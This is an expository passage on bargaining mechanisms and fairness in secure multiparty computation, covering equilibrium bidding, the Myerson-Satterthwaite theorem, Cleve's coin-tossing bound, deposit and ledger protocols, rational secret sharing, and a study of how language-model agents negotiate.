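Assume that each side knows its own limit and considers every limit from 0 to 100 equally likely for the other. If the seller always asked for exactly its limit, a buyer with a limit of 70 would gain 12.3 on average by bidding 70, but 16.3 by bidding 46.7. So the buyer would lie, and the seller has similar reasons to exaggerate. The question is where this ends. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The best-known equilibrium here is linear:

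buyer's bid = ⅔ × limit + 8.33

seller's ask = ⅔ × limit + 25

Liang, in *Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, derives it by working out each side's best reply to the other. Under the seller's formula, asks are spread evenly between 25 and 91.7. A bid of b therefore succeeds with probability (b − 25)/66.7, and the average price in that case is (3b + 25)/4. A buyer with limit v can expect to gain

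(v − (3b + 25)/4) × (b − 25)/66.7,

which is highest when b is ⅔v + 8.33. With a limit of 70, the buyer bids 55. This gives it a 45% chance of a deal and an average gain of 22.5 if the deal happens, or 10.1 overall. An honest bid of 70 would raise the chance to 67.5% but lower the overall gain to 7.6.

In the running example, the buyer submits 55 and the seller, whose limit is 50, submits 58.3. The protocol correctly reports that there is no deal, and they miss a trade worth 20. They trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25.

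People seem to bargain much as Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium predicts. In two experiments reported in *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), participants bargained for 50 rounds each, and their offers agreed well with the equilibrium.

The same rule has other equilibria. In one that Liang describes, both sides expect a particular price, say 60. Buyers with a limit of at least 60 bid 60 and the rest bid 0, while sellers with a limit of at most 60 ask for 60 and the rest ask for 100. The buyer and seller in the example would then trade, but they would need to share that expectation beforehand, and the cryptography doesn't provide it.

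### Moving the lie into the protocol

A designer can always replace a rule that gives the parties a reason to lie with one that doesn't. The revelation principle states that for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, some rule produces the same results and makes honest reporting an equilibrium.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain why. An intermediary asks both sides for their true limits, works out what each would have offered in the original game, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the intermediary, it could also have gained in the original game by making the offer that matches the false limit, so its original strategy wouldn't have been part of an equilibrium.

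MPC can act as this intermediary. The circuit lowers the buyer's 70 to 55, raises the seller's 50 to 58.3, and compares the results. The parties trade if the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's, at a price of one third of (buyer's limit + seller's limit + 50). Both can now enter their true limits, but they still don't get a deal, because their limits are only 20 apart.

This spares the agents from calculating a good bid, which helps agents that are bad at it. However, unlike with a fixed price, the designer has to know what each side believes about the other's limit. The ⅔ in the formulas comes from assuming that all limits are equally likely, and under other beliefs honesty may not be the best strategy.

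### No rule captures every worthwhile deal

Because of the revelation principle, whatever is impossible for honest rules is impossible for every form of bargaining, with or without cryptography. Myerson and Satterthwaite used this to prove that no rule can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's, and only then. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over a single item, and each knows only its own limit.
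- The two limits are independent. Each can lie anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Both take part voluntarily, so neither expects to lose by it.
- Nobody outside adds money.

An example with limits spread evenly from 0 to 100 shows why. Suppose a rule achieved every worthwhile deal and made honesty an equilibrium. A buyer with a limit of 71 could claim 70. It would get the same deals at the same prices as a buyer whose limit really is 70, and each deal would be worth 1 more to it. Since a buyer who claims 70 has a 70% chance of a deal, the rule must give the buyer with 71 an expected gain at least 0.7 higher than the buyer with 70 gets, to keep it honest. Adding up these increments from a limit of 0 gives an expected gain of about 24.5 for a buyer with a limit of 70, and 16.7 on average over all buyers. Sellers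 need another 16.7 for the same reason. But the deals create only 16.7 per pair on average, so an outsider would have to pay the other 16.7.

The theorem can fail if limits can't take every value in the interval. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 achieves every worthwhile deal. Even a small probability of values in between makes this impossible again.

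Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved that no rule beats the linear equilibrium of the midpoint price when limits are evenly spread. The table shows averages over all pairs of buyers and sellers, including those that don't trade.

| Rule | Pairs that trade | Average gain per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal (impossible) | 50% | 16.7 |
| Midpoint price, linear equilibrium | 28% | 14.1 |
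| Fixed price of 50 | 25% | 12.5 |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | 12.5% | 8.3, half of it for the broker |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the best achievable gain is 9/64 and the unattainable ideal is 1/6. The midpoint rule loses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the gains, because the lost deals are the small ones. A fixed price does almost as well and is much simpler. MPC can't prevent lies, but one reason to use it is that a protocol doesn't need to make a profit. A broker that controls the only channel between the two sides earns the most by blocking every deal with a gap of less than 50 (last row).

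### When a liar can correct the result

Sometimes the parties aren't trading and only want the result. Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, consider agents that mainly want the correct result but would also prefer the others to get it wrong. Their example is biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence to publish, but would rather be the only author.

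Suppose a buyer and a seller each send one bit to a trusted intermediary, which announces the XOR of the two. Both hold a 1, so the correct answer is 0. If the buyer enters 0 instead, the intermediary announces 1. The buyer knows its lie flipped the answer, so it can recover the correct one, while the seller believes the wrong one. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a function reversible.

AND has a different weakness. An agent that holds a 0 already knows the answer is 0. It loses nothing by entering 1, and if the other agent holds a 1, that agent will wrongly believe the answer is 1. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a function dominated if an agent's input can settle the result by itself.

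They prove that honesty is an equilibrium exactly when the function is neither reversible nor dominated. A majority vote among three agents passes both tests. If an agent with a 1 enters 0 and hears that the majority is 0, the answer is correct if the other two both hold 0 and wrong if they hold one of each, and the agent can't tell which is the case. With two agents and one bit each, every function that depends on both bits fails, because it is XOR, its opposite, or a version of AND with some of the bits reversed.

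These tests suggest that a joint computation is worthwhile when no party can know the result in advance or recover the true result after lying about its input. Averages fail the second test. If one of five firms overstates its costs by 100, the average comes out 20 too high, and only that firm knows to subtract 20. A median is safer, because a firm that distorts it usually can't tell by how much.

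When two agents compare price limits, almost any party that enters a false limit risks not learning whether the true limits allow a deal. If a buyer with a limit of 70 enters 60 and gets "no deal", the seller's limit could be 65, which would have allowed a deal, or 80, which would not. If limits range from 0 to 100, the only exceptions are a buyer with a limit of 100 and a seller with a limit of 0, who know beforehand that a deal is possible.

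Making the result binding can also discourage false inputs. Earlier, the buyer and the seller used a garbled AND gate to find out whether both would trade at 60. This fails Shoham and Tennenholtz's test if the result commits neither party to anything. But if they must trade when both enter 1, an unwilling party that enters 1 risks having to trade at a loss.

Payments can sometimes make agents enter true inputs. If the inputs are independent, small payments can work for a dominated function but not for a reversible one. If the inputs are correlated, payments can make honesty an equilibrium for any function of bits, because each agent's report helps predict the others' reports. The intermediary can offer each agent a bet on the others' reports that is attractive only if the agent reports its own input truthfully.

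McGrew and colleagues add two motives, keeping one's own input private and curiosity about the inputs of others. If agents care more about privacy than about the result, honesty also requires that no result ever lets one agent deduce another's input with certainty. MPC can't prevent such deductions, because they use only the output. If curiosity matters most, agents will enter whichever input tends to reveal more about the others' inputs. If agents care most about keeping others from the correct result, they can't compute any function honestly.

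### Does secrecy make honesty easier?

In a single sale at a midpoint price, secrecy doesn't remove the reason to lie. The buyer bids 55 because its bid affects the price, and it would bid the same even through a perfectly discreet intermediary.

When auctions are repeated, a bidder whose bid may help set the minimum price in a later auction has a reason to bid less, even in a second-price auction. If MPC hides the winning bid, the winner no longer has that reason, but the auctioneer still learns the runner-up's bid from the price. A runner-up who plans to bid again for a similar item may therefore want to bid low.

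When a trade is priced at the midpoint of the two offers, each side can work out the other's limit even if both lie, as long as they know the equilibrium bidding formula. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 90 bids 68.3 and the seller asks for 58.3, so they trade at 63.3. The seller can work out the buyer's bid from this price and its own ask, then use the formula to find the limit of 90. A buyer that expects to deal with the seller again therefore has a reason to bid even lower than the formula suggests.

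A failed negotiation creates a similar problem. After "no deal", the buyer with a limit of 70 knows only that the seller's limit is above 45. There is still a 45% chance that it is below 70, so the buyer wants to try again. If both sides expect a second attempt, they have less reason to make a good offer in the first. The best rule for a single negotiation works only if "no deal" is final, and a protocol can't stop the parties from talking afterwards.

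Secrecy can even protect liars. In open bargaining, a seller that says it won't accept less than 58 and then sells to someone else for 52 may lose its reputation for honesty. If it enters 58 as its minimum in an MPC that reports only "no deal", nobody finds out what it claimed.

### How language models bargain

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five language models from 2025. Each model bargained with every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller. The agents had hidden limits, could look up past market prices, and exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds. A worthwhile deal existed in two thirds of the cases.

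In these cases, the agents reached a deal 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role. These rates aren't directly comparable to the linear equilibrium, which achieves 56% of worthwhile deals, because the agents had several rounds to correct an extreme offer and the sellers' limits were always below the lowest past price, which left room for a deal in many cases.

OpenAI's o3 exaggerated the most and did best. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its limit on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly and kept 77% of the gains from its deals. In a sealed protocol with a single offer, such an opening would usually have prevented a deal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining room per round, which quickly revealed what it was willing to pay, and it kept only 24% of the gains. It also reached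 the fewest deals, despite conceding so much.

Some agents let the other side persuade them to go past their own limits. When no worthwhile deal existed and o3 was the buyer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. A sealed protocol would prevent this, because its circuit can't go below the limit the seller entered, whatever the buyer says.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models to bargain. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error brought the number of deals back up but reduced the models' share.

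An agent may not be honest even where honesty is optimal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two small models from Meta in second-price auctions with three bidders. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model. That bidder bid its exact value of 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

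In Albayaydh and Zhao's setup, the next-highest value was 65, so these errors probably cost the winner nothing. If a rival had valued the item at 85 or 95, the errors could have made the winner lose the item or overpay. The study is small, and the researchers had to repeat one run because their software had misread the bids. They also propose software that checks agents' messages against the auction's rules, such as whether a revealed bid matches its commitment, but a bid of 75 from an agent that values the item at 90 would pass that check.

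## What if a party quits once it knows the result?

Suppose the buyer and the seller compute a midpoint price with a garbled circuit, and the buyer decodes the result first. It sees a price of 60, from which it can work out that the seller would accept 50. The buyer then quits without passing the result on and asks another seller for a better offer. The first seller doesn't learn the price, or even that a deal was possible. If the seller decodes first, it could do the same.

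Security with abort, the usual guarantee without an honest majority, doesn't prevent this.

### What a protocol can guarantee

Cohen and Lindell (2016) show in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* that fairness and guaranteed output are different properties, although cryptographers often treat them as the same.

| Guarantee | Can a cheat learn the result alone? | Can a cheat keep everyone from getting it? | Do the others learn who cheated? |
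|---|---|---|---|
| Security with abort | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Security with identifiable abort | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | No | Yes | Not always |
| Guaranteed output | No | No | Not always |

With two parties, fairness is enough to guarantee an output. If the buyer quits before anyone knows the result, the seller can substitute a default value for the buyer's input and compute the function alone. In a larger group, the honest parties may not know whose input to replace, and in an election they might overwrite an honest vote. A group with a broadcast channel can guarantee an output for any function it can compute fairly. Cohen and Lindell prove that without a broadcast channel, three parties can compute a majority vote fairly but can't guarantee an output.

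Identifiable abort lets a group exclude whoever cheated and start again, so nobody can block the computation forever. In *Efficient secure multiparty computation with identifiable abort*, Baum, Orsini and Scholl presented the first efficient protocol of this kind for groups without an honest majority. Identifiable abort is less useful when the only parties are a buyer and a seller. Each knows when the other has stopped, but an outsider can't tell whether the buyer withheld the last message or the seller is falsely claiming that it never arrived.

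Fairness ensures only that the seller learns the price too, so the buyer can still refuse to buy. For the result to bind both sides, the protocol has to output something enforceable, such as a signed contract.

### Why two parties can't toss a fair coin

An honest majority can finish the computation without the quitter, but two parties can't achieve fairness in general. Cleve proved this in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) by showing that two parties can't fairly generate even a single random bit.

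In a coin-tossing protocol that goes back to Manuel Blum, the seller commits to a bit, the buyer replies with a bit, and the seller opens the commitment. The result is the XOR of the two bits. The seller knows the result before it opens the commitment, and can refuse to open it if the result is not the one it wants. If the buyer then tosses its own coin as a replacement, the seller gets the result it wants 75% of the time.

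More rounds reduce this advantage but can't eliminate it. Cleve considers protocols in which an honest party must output a bit even if the other side quits. If honest parties always agree and the protocol has r rounds, each with one message in each direction, one party can shift the other's probability of outputting 1 away from 50% by at least 1/(8r + 2). For 101 rounds, this is about 0.12 percentage points.

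The proof uses each party's fallback, the bit it would output if the other party stopped at that moment. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so if they are also unbiased, they match with probability 1/2. (If one is biased, the other party can exploit that by quitting immediately.) At the end, the fallbacks always match. The parties update them 2r times in total, so at least one update must raise the probability of a match by at least 1/(4r).

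Suppose this happens when the seller receives a certain message from the buyer. A buyer that wants the coin to be 1 looks at its own fallback before sending the message:

- If its fallback is 1, it sends the message and then quits. The seller outputs its new fallback, which matches the buyer's more often.
- If its fallback is 0, it quits at once. The seller outputs its old fallback, which matches the buyer's less often.

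A buyer that wants a 0 does the reverse. The biases from these two strategies add up to the jump in the probability of a match, so one of them must gain at least half the jump, or 1/(8r). Cleve's exact bound is slightly lower because it also covers biased starting fallbacks. The cheating party only has to stop at the right time. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the party never sends a wrong message and needs no unusual computing power.

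The theorem also rules out a fair protocol for XOR, because two parties who had one could each enter a random bit and get a fair coin. So no general method can make every two-party computation fair. Cleve extends the result to larger groups by splitting them into two halves and treating each half as one party, which shows that half of the group is enough to cheat.

### Hiding the decisive round

For more than twenty years, the best protocols known were much worse than Cleve's bound. They repeated Blum's toss many times and took the majority. With 101 tosses, a party can get its preferred result about 54% of the time by refusing to open the first unwelcome coin and leaving the rest to the other side. This advantage shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. *Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) traces the approach to a 1985 manuscript, where the bias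 also grows with the number of parties.

*An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2009) gives a protocol that comes within a factor of about two of Cleve's bound. The two parties first run an ordinary secure computation that picks a secret round at random. For every earlier round, it draws an independent random bit for each party. From the secret round onward, it assigns both parties the same bit, which is the result of the toss. The computation splits all these bits into shares, so neither party can read them yet.

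The parties then exchange their shares round by round. If one quits, the other outputs the last bit it recovered. Quitting helps only in the secret round, because before it a party has seen only meaningless bits, and after it the other side already has the coin. A cheater quits in that round with probability at most 1/r. Even then, the other side's previous bit equals the real coin half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r).

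A refinement halves the bias to about 1/(4r), or 0.25 percentage points for 101 rounds, by also randomising which party sees the real coin first. The setup needs oblivious transfer, and Moran and colleagues left open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

### Comparing two limits fairly

Two parties can compute AND with complete fairness, and can also compare two numbers with complete fairness if the range is small. Gordon, Hazay and colleagues showed this in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (2008). Cryptographers had long assumed that Cleve's theorem ruled out fairness for every interesting two-party function.

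In a version adapted to the running example, the buyer and the seller go through the prices from 0 to 100, one per round. A setup computation prepares a list of 101 entries for each party, all blank except the one at that party's own limit, which contains the answer. It then splits both lists into shares. In each round, the buyer first sends the share that opens the seller's entry for that price, and the seller then sends the share that opens the buyer's entry.

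The seller therefore learns in round 50 that there is a deal, and the buyer learns it in round 70. Neither can tell when the other gets its answer.

If the seller quits in round 50, a buyer still waiting for its answer concludes that there is a deal. This is correct if the seller already has its answer, because the seller's limit must then be at most 50 and the waiting buyer's limit is at least 50. A seller that quits before reaching its own limit has learned nothing and has only acted as if its limit were 50. If the buyer quits, a seller still waiting concludes that there is no deal, because a buyer that already has its answer must have a limit below the seller's.

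The drawback is the number of rounds. At 40 milliseconds per message, 101 rounds take about 8 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for the unfair version. With 32-bit prices, the protocol would take almost 11 years.

In *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, Asharov, Beimel and colleagues later settled which yes-or-no functions two parties can compute fairly. They write the function as a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for each input of one party and a column for each input of the other. A fair protocol exists exactly when some weighted sum of the rows, or of the columns, is all 0s or all 1s. The weights must add up to 1 but may be negative.

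Comparing limits passes this test because a buyer with a limit of 100 has a deal with every seller, so that buyer's row contains only 1s. XOR fails because its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Combining them with weights w and 1 − w gives (1 − w, w), which is never (0, 0) or (1, 1).

### Accepting a small risk

This test covers only yes-or-no results, so it doesn't show whether the buyer and the seller can compute a price fairly. They can instead limit the risk of unfairness with a 1/p-secure protocol. A protocol is 1/p-secure if no efficient test can tell it from the fair ideal with an advantage of more than 1/p plus a negligible amount. Gordon and Katz achieve this for many functions in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (2010), again with a secret round.

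Before the secret round, the buyer sees prices computed from its own limit and a random limit for the seller. From the secret round onward, it sees the real price. A buyer that already suspects a price of 60 could quit as soon as 60 appears. But each fake price has at least a 1 in 101 chance of being 60, so the buyer can't be sure it has reached the secret round. With 101 × p rounds, the buyer quits in the secret round with probability at most 1/p.

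For p = 20, the protocol needs 2,020 rounds, which take about 2.7 minutes between continents. The limits stay private even if fairness fails. The method works only if at least one party's inputs, or the possible results, come from a reasonably small set. Gordon and Katz prove that without such a restriction, some functions can't be 1/p-secure for any p above 2.

### Gradual release

An older approach is to reveal the result little by little. Suppose each side has an encrypted copy of the price, and the other side holds the key to it. They take turns revealing one bit of the key they hold, with a proof that the bit is correct. If the buyer quits after receiving a bit, it has one fewer bit left to guess than the seller, so it can find its key by trial and error with half as much work as the seller.

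This assumes that both sides have similar computing power. If the seller would need a day to find its key, a buyer with a machine 1,000 times as fast would need 43 seconds. The designers must also know fairly precisely how long the search takes. Gordon and Katz add that the protocol doesn't specify when an honest party should start searching. A buyer that knows how long the seller is willing to search can quit just before the search becomes that short.

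Other protocols give both sides an unreliable answer and make it more accurate in each round. This lets a party influence the result by quitting. Suppose two agents each hold a random number from 0 to 100 and test whether the numbers are equal. The answer should be yes about 1% of the time. A cheat who quits after the first round, when the answer is still almost random, can leave the other side with a yes about half the time.

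### An arbiter for disputes

The parties can also name an arbiter who takes part only if something goes wrong. Cryptographers call such protocols optimistic. The joint computation splits the price into two shares and gives one to each side. It also gives each side a copy of the other's share, encrypted so that only the arbiter can read it. The two sides then exchange their shares.

If the buyer takes the seller's share and disappears, the seller sends the arbiter the encrypted copy of the buyer's share. Before decrypting it, the arbiter collects the seller's share and holds it for the buyer. Otherwise, a dishonest seller could use the arbiter to learn the price without the buyer learning it. Because the arbiter ends up with both shares, the two sides should mask the price beforehand with a random number they both know.

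Using an arbiter is fast and gives complete fairness, but both sides must trust the arbiter to be available and impartial. An arbiter that secretly helps the buyer can ignore the seller's request.

### Deposits

A protocol can also compensate a party left without the result when the other quits. *Fair Two-Party Computations via Bitcoin Deposits* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) proposed this for any two-party computation, including contract signing, but it required a small change to Bitcoin. *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) uses a timed commitment as its building block, and whoever makes the commitment must open it by a deadline or pay a fine.

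*How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) uses a building block called claim-or-refund. One party locks up money that the other can claim by publishing certain secret data before a deadline. If the money isn't claimed in time, it goes back to the party who locked it up. With a deposit of 15, the buyer and the seller could proceed as follows.

1. A joint computation gives each side one share of the masked price and commitments to both shares.
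2. The seller locks up 15, which the buyer can claim by publishing both shares by Thursday.
3. The buyer locks up 15, which the seller can claim by publishing the seller's share by Wednesday.
4. The seller publishes its share and collects the buyer's 15. The buyer now knows the price.
5. The buyer publishes both shares and collects the seller's 15. Both sides know the price, and neither has lost money.

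If the buyer stays silent after step 4, the seller keeps the buyer's 15 and gets its own deposit back after Thursday. If the seller never publishes its share, neither side learns the price and both get their money back.

The deposit must exceed what a party could gain by quitting. Suppose the buyer has to buy at 60 if it completes the protocol. If it quits after learning that the first seller would accept 50, it could use that knowledge to get the item from a second seller for 48. Quitting would save 12 but forfeit a deposit of 15, so the buyer completes the protocol. With a deposit of 10, it would quit and gain 2.

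The seller can't easily work out the figure of 12, because it depends on offers only the buyer knows about. Asking the buyer doesn't help, since a buyer that plans to quit would name a low figure to keep the deposit small. The buyer may also be able to use the price more than once. A buyer that needs 200 items could save 2,400, and a rival of the seller might pay for the information. The parties must agree on the deposit before either knows the result, so it has to cover the most valuable result they consider possible.

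Setting a very high deposit to be safe ties up money and increases what an honest agent loses if its connection drops at the wrong time. At a deposit of 15 each, an agent with 1,000 negotiations under way would have 15,000 locked up. Deposits can also grow quickly in larger groups. Bartoletti and Zunino (2017), in *Constant-deposit multiparty lotteries on Bitcoin*, note that earlier Bitcoin lotteries required each player to make a deposit that grew with the square of the number of players, so it would be 100 times as large with 100 players as with 10. Their own lottery keeps the deposit constant.

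### Unlocking the result in public

Deposits make quitting expensive but don't give the other side the result. In 2017, Arka Rai Choudhuri and colleagues showed how a public ledger can provide complete fairness for any function, even if most parties are dishonest. The joint computation encrypts the result so that decrypting it requires proof that a certain token is on the ledger. Each side holds half of the token. A buyer that gets the seller's half first still has to publish the whole token to read the price, and the seller can then use the published token to read it too.

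This doesn't contradict Cleve's theorem, because the ledger acts as an additional participant that neither side can block. Both sides must trust the ledger to accept every valid entry and show everyone the same content.

The encryption is the difficult part. Without special hardware, Choudhuri and colleagues use witness encryption, which lets anyone decrypt a message if they have a witness, or proof, for a chosen statement. Here the statement is that the token is on the ledger. Known general constructions of witness encryption are far too slow for practical use, so the practical version uses secure enclaves that release the result only after checking the ledger. Both sides must therefore also trust the hardware.

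## Would self-interested parties follow the protocol?

A buyer's agent will deviate from the protocol if it expects to gain by it, but it doesn't want to wreck the computation for its own sake. The usual division into honest and malicious parties therefore doesn't describe it very well. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) instead assumes that every party is rational and follows the protocol only when this gives it the best result it can expect.

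Neither this model nor the usual one is strictly stronger. A protocol for rational parties doesn't need any of them to be honest, but it may fail against someone who ruins the computation even though doing so leaves them worse off.

### Why nobody sends a share

Suppose the buyer and the seller each hold one share of a jointly computed price and are meant to exchange them simultaneously. Halpern and Teague assume each party wants above all to learn the result, and otherwise wants as few others as possible to learn it. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of heirs who each hold a share of the secret location of a pot of gold.

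The buyer and seller send their shares at the same moment, so the buyer's message can't influence the seller's. If the seller sends its share, the buyer learns the price either way, and withholding its own share keeps the price from the seller. If the seller sends nothing, the buyer learns nothing either way, and sending its share would only give the seller the price. So the buyer withholds its share. The seller reasons the same way, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither learns the price, although both would have preferred an exchange.

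Creating more shares than are needed to reconstruct a secret doesn't solve the problem of servers withholding them. If any two of three shares are enough and all three servers send theirs, everyone would still learn the secret if one server stayed silent, so sending is an equilibrium. But a server never does worse by staying silent, and it does better if only one of the others sends. Sending is therefore a weakly dominated strategy, and Halpern and Teague reject equilibria that rely on such strategies.

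Adding rounds doesn't help either if everyone knows which is the last. If the parties exchange information over ten rounds, nobody gains by sending anything in round 10, because no reply will follow. In round 9, both sides know that round 10 will be silent whatever they do, so they send nothing then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 8 and every earlier round. Halpern and Teague prove that this happens in any protocol with a known upper limit on its length, for secret sharing and for every function whose result can vary. All the standard MPC protocols have such a limit, as do the protocols Halpern and Teague found for exchanging secrets.

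The formal proof is much harder than this sketch, because it must show at each step that the other parties still have plausible strategies against which sending does harm. The result also depends on what counts as a reasonable equilibrium, and Halpern and Teague note that it doesn't hold if each party allows for a small chance that the others act by mistake.

### Hiding the round that counts

Parties will cooperate if they can't tell which round is the last. *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) describes a simple way to arrange this. Suppose an honest dealer knows the price is 60. In each round, the dealer splits 60 into two shares with probability b, and otherwise splits a number that can't be a price, such as 700. All arithmetic is modulo 1009.

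| Round | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 812 | 257 | 60 |
| Fake | 812 | 897 | 700 |

The dealer gives each side a share, and both sides send their shares to each other at the same time. If the sum is at most 100, it is the price and they stop. If it is higher, the dealer hands out new shares. A buyer that receives 812 from the dealer can't tell whether the sum will be the price. If one side withholds its share, the other never sends anything again.

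Suppose learning the price alone is worth 3 to a party, both learning it is worth 2, and neither learning it is worth 1. A party that follows the protocol gets 2. A party that withholds its share learns the price alone with probability b and otherwise never learns it, so it can expect

3b + 1 × (1 − b) = 1 + 2b.

This is less than 2 as long as b is below one half. With b = 0.4, withholding is worth 1.8, and the parties need 1/b = 2.5 rounds on average. With b = 0.6, withholding would be worth 2.2, and both would withhold. If learning the price alone were worth more, b would have to be smaller, and the exchange would take more rounds. At a value of 11, for example, b would have to be below one tenth, and the exchange would take more than ten rounds on average.

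Halpern and Teague had proposed a more complicated method for three parties. Each party secretly tosses a biased coin, and together they compute whether the number of heads is odd. A party sends its share only if the number is odd and its own coin shows heads. The other two coins must then show either both heads or both tails, and withholding the share would benefit the party only if they show heads. If heads has a probability of 0.4, withholding succeeds 31% of the time, and the protocol takes 78 rounds of messages on average. Gordon and Katz get the same deterrent with b = 0.31 and about three exchanges of shares. Halpern and Teague had also claimed that no such method could work for two parties, but they assumed in their proof that the dealer always hands out shares of the real secret.

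A dealer that knows the price is the intermediary the agents wanted to avoid. Gordon and Katz replace it with a small MPC in each round, which takes the parties' original shares and produces new shares of either the real result or a fake one. This works for any function, provided the parties want to enter their true inputs.

### Taking turns

The protocol also requires both sides to send at exactly the same time. If either side could wait for the other's share, both would wait forever. Committing to the shares beforehand wouldn't help, because one side would still have to open its commitment first.

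Encryption causes a further problem because the parties would have had time to break it after an enormous but known number of rounds. This gives the protocol a last round and restarts the backward induction. Gillat Kol and Moni Naor pointed this out in 2008 and designed protocols that avoid it, including for channels on which the parties take turns sending messages. *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* (Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, 2010) presents protocols that need neither simultaneous messages nor a broadcast channel and that tolerate networks with no fixed limit on delays. Halpern and Teague had conjectured that protocols for networks with unlimited delays were impossible, although Fuchsbauer and colleagues use different notions of equilibrium.

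### When self-interest makes fairness possible

Cleve proved that two parties can't compute every function fairly if one of them is malicious. In 2011, Gilad Asharov, Ran Canetti and Carmit Hazay found a case in which rational parties can't compute a function fairly either. In this case, two agents each hold a random bit and want to learn the XOR of the two bits. An agent gets 1 if only it ends up with the right answer, −1 if only the other does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

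Groce and Katz (2012), in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, point out that these agents have no reason to compute anything. With a perfect intermediary, both get the right answer and a value of 0. If they guess, each is right half the time, and the average value is also 0. If both being right is instead worth 1/2 to each agent, using the intermediary gives each of them 1/2, while guessing gives an average of only 1/8. Groce and Katz prove that whenever both parties strictly prefer using the intermediary honestly to any alternative, some protocol without an intermediary makes cooperation an equilibrium.

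As in the fair coin toss described earlier, the protocol hides which round is decisive, and an agent whose partner quits uses the last value it saw. Before the decisive round, each agent sees only values it could have guessed from its own input.

Suppose the first agent to see its value quits immediately. If this is the decisive round, the quitter is right and the other agent is right only half the time, which is worth 3/4 to the quitter on average. If the decisive round is still to come, both have random bits, which is worth 1/8. Continuing is worth 1/2, so it is better than quitting as long as the chance of being in the decisive round is below 60%. Under the original values, continuing is worth 0 and quitting is worth more than 0 however small that chance is, so hiding which round is decisive can't make continuing the better choice.

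The protocol doesn't contradict Cleve's theorem, because a malicious agent can still quit at the right moment by luck. It has a fixed maximum length, so it wouldn't pass Halpern and Teague's stricter test. Groce and Katz show only that neither agent gains by deviating alone, and leave stronger kinds of equilibrium to later work.

### Coalitions and honest minorities

An equilibrium of this kind doesn't account for parties that deviate together. For larger groups, Halpern and Teague have members send their shares to three leaders, who then run the three-party protocol. Gordon and Katz point out that the leaders could pool the shares and keep the secret to themselves.

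In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Abraham, Dolev and colleagues require an equilibrium in which no member of a coalition of up to k parties can do better, even if the whole coalition deviates. They show that such equilibria exist for both secret sharing and MPC if the parties prefer to learn the result. In the same year, Anna Lysyanskaya and Nikos Triandopoulos studied groups that mix rational parties with a few malicious ones, who may do damage without gaining from it.

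A few honest parties can make the problem easier because they send their messages even in the last round, whereas backward induction starts from the claim that nobody does. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2009) gives a protocol for many rational parties and a small honest minority that takes only two rounds on an ordinary broadcast channel.

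### An attacker with a budget

Sometimes the parties trust each other and worry about an outsider who might bribe or hack them. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which a designer picks a protocol and an attacker then picks the most profitable attack on it. The attacker's payoff rises if it breaks privacy or falsifies the result, and falls with each party it corrupts.

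Suppose five servers run an auction, and corrupting each server costs 10. If the bids are worth 25 to an attacker and the protocol keeps them secret unless three servers are corrupt, the attacker would have to spend 30 to learn them and would lose 5. The protocol must also keep the results correct when most servers are corrupt, or the attacker could profit by changing them. Designers usually just assume an honest majority, which here means that at most two servers are corrupt. In this example, the designer has a reason to expect an honest majority, and can check it by comparing the cost of corrupting three servers with the value of the bids.

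With two parties, the attacker may profit whatever protocol the designer chooses. Suppose corrupting one party costs 10, and breaking either privacy or correctness is worth 30. If the corrupted party always receives the result first, the attacker makes a net gain of 20. Garay and colleagues let the protocol decide at random who receives it first, which reduces the average net gain to 30/2 − 10 = 5. They prove that for some functions no protocol can reduce it further. For functions with a partially fair protocol, the designer can make the risk of unfairness small enough that corruption is unprofitable. If breaking the protocol is worth 100 and succeeds one time in twenty, the attacker spends 10 to win about 5 on average.

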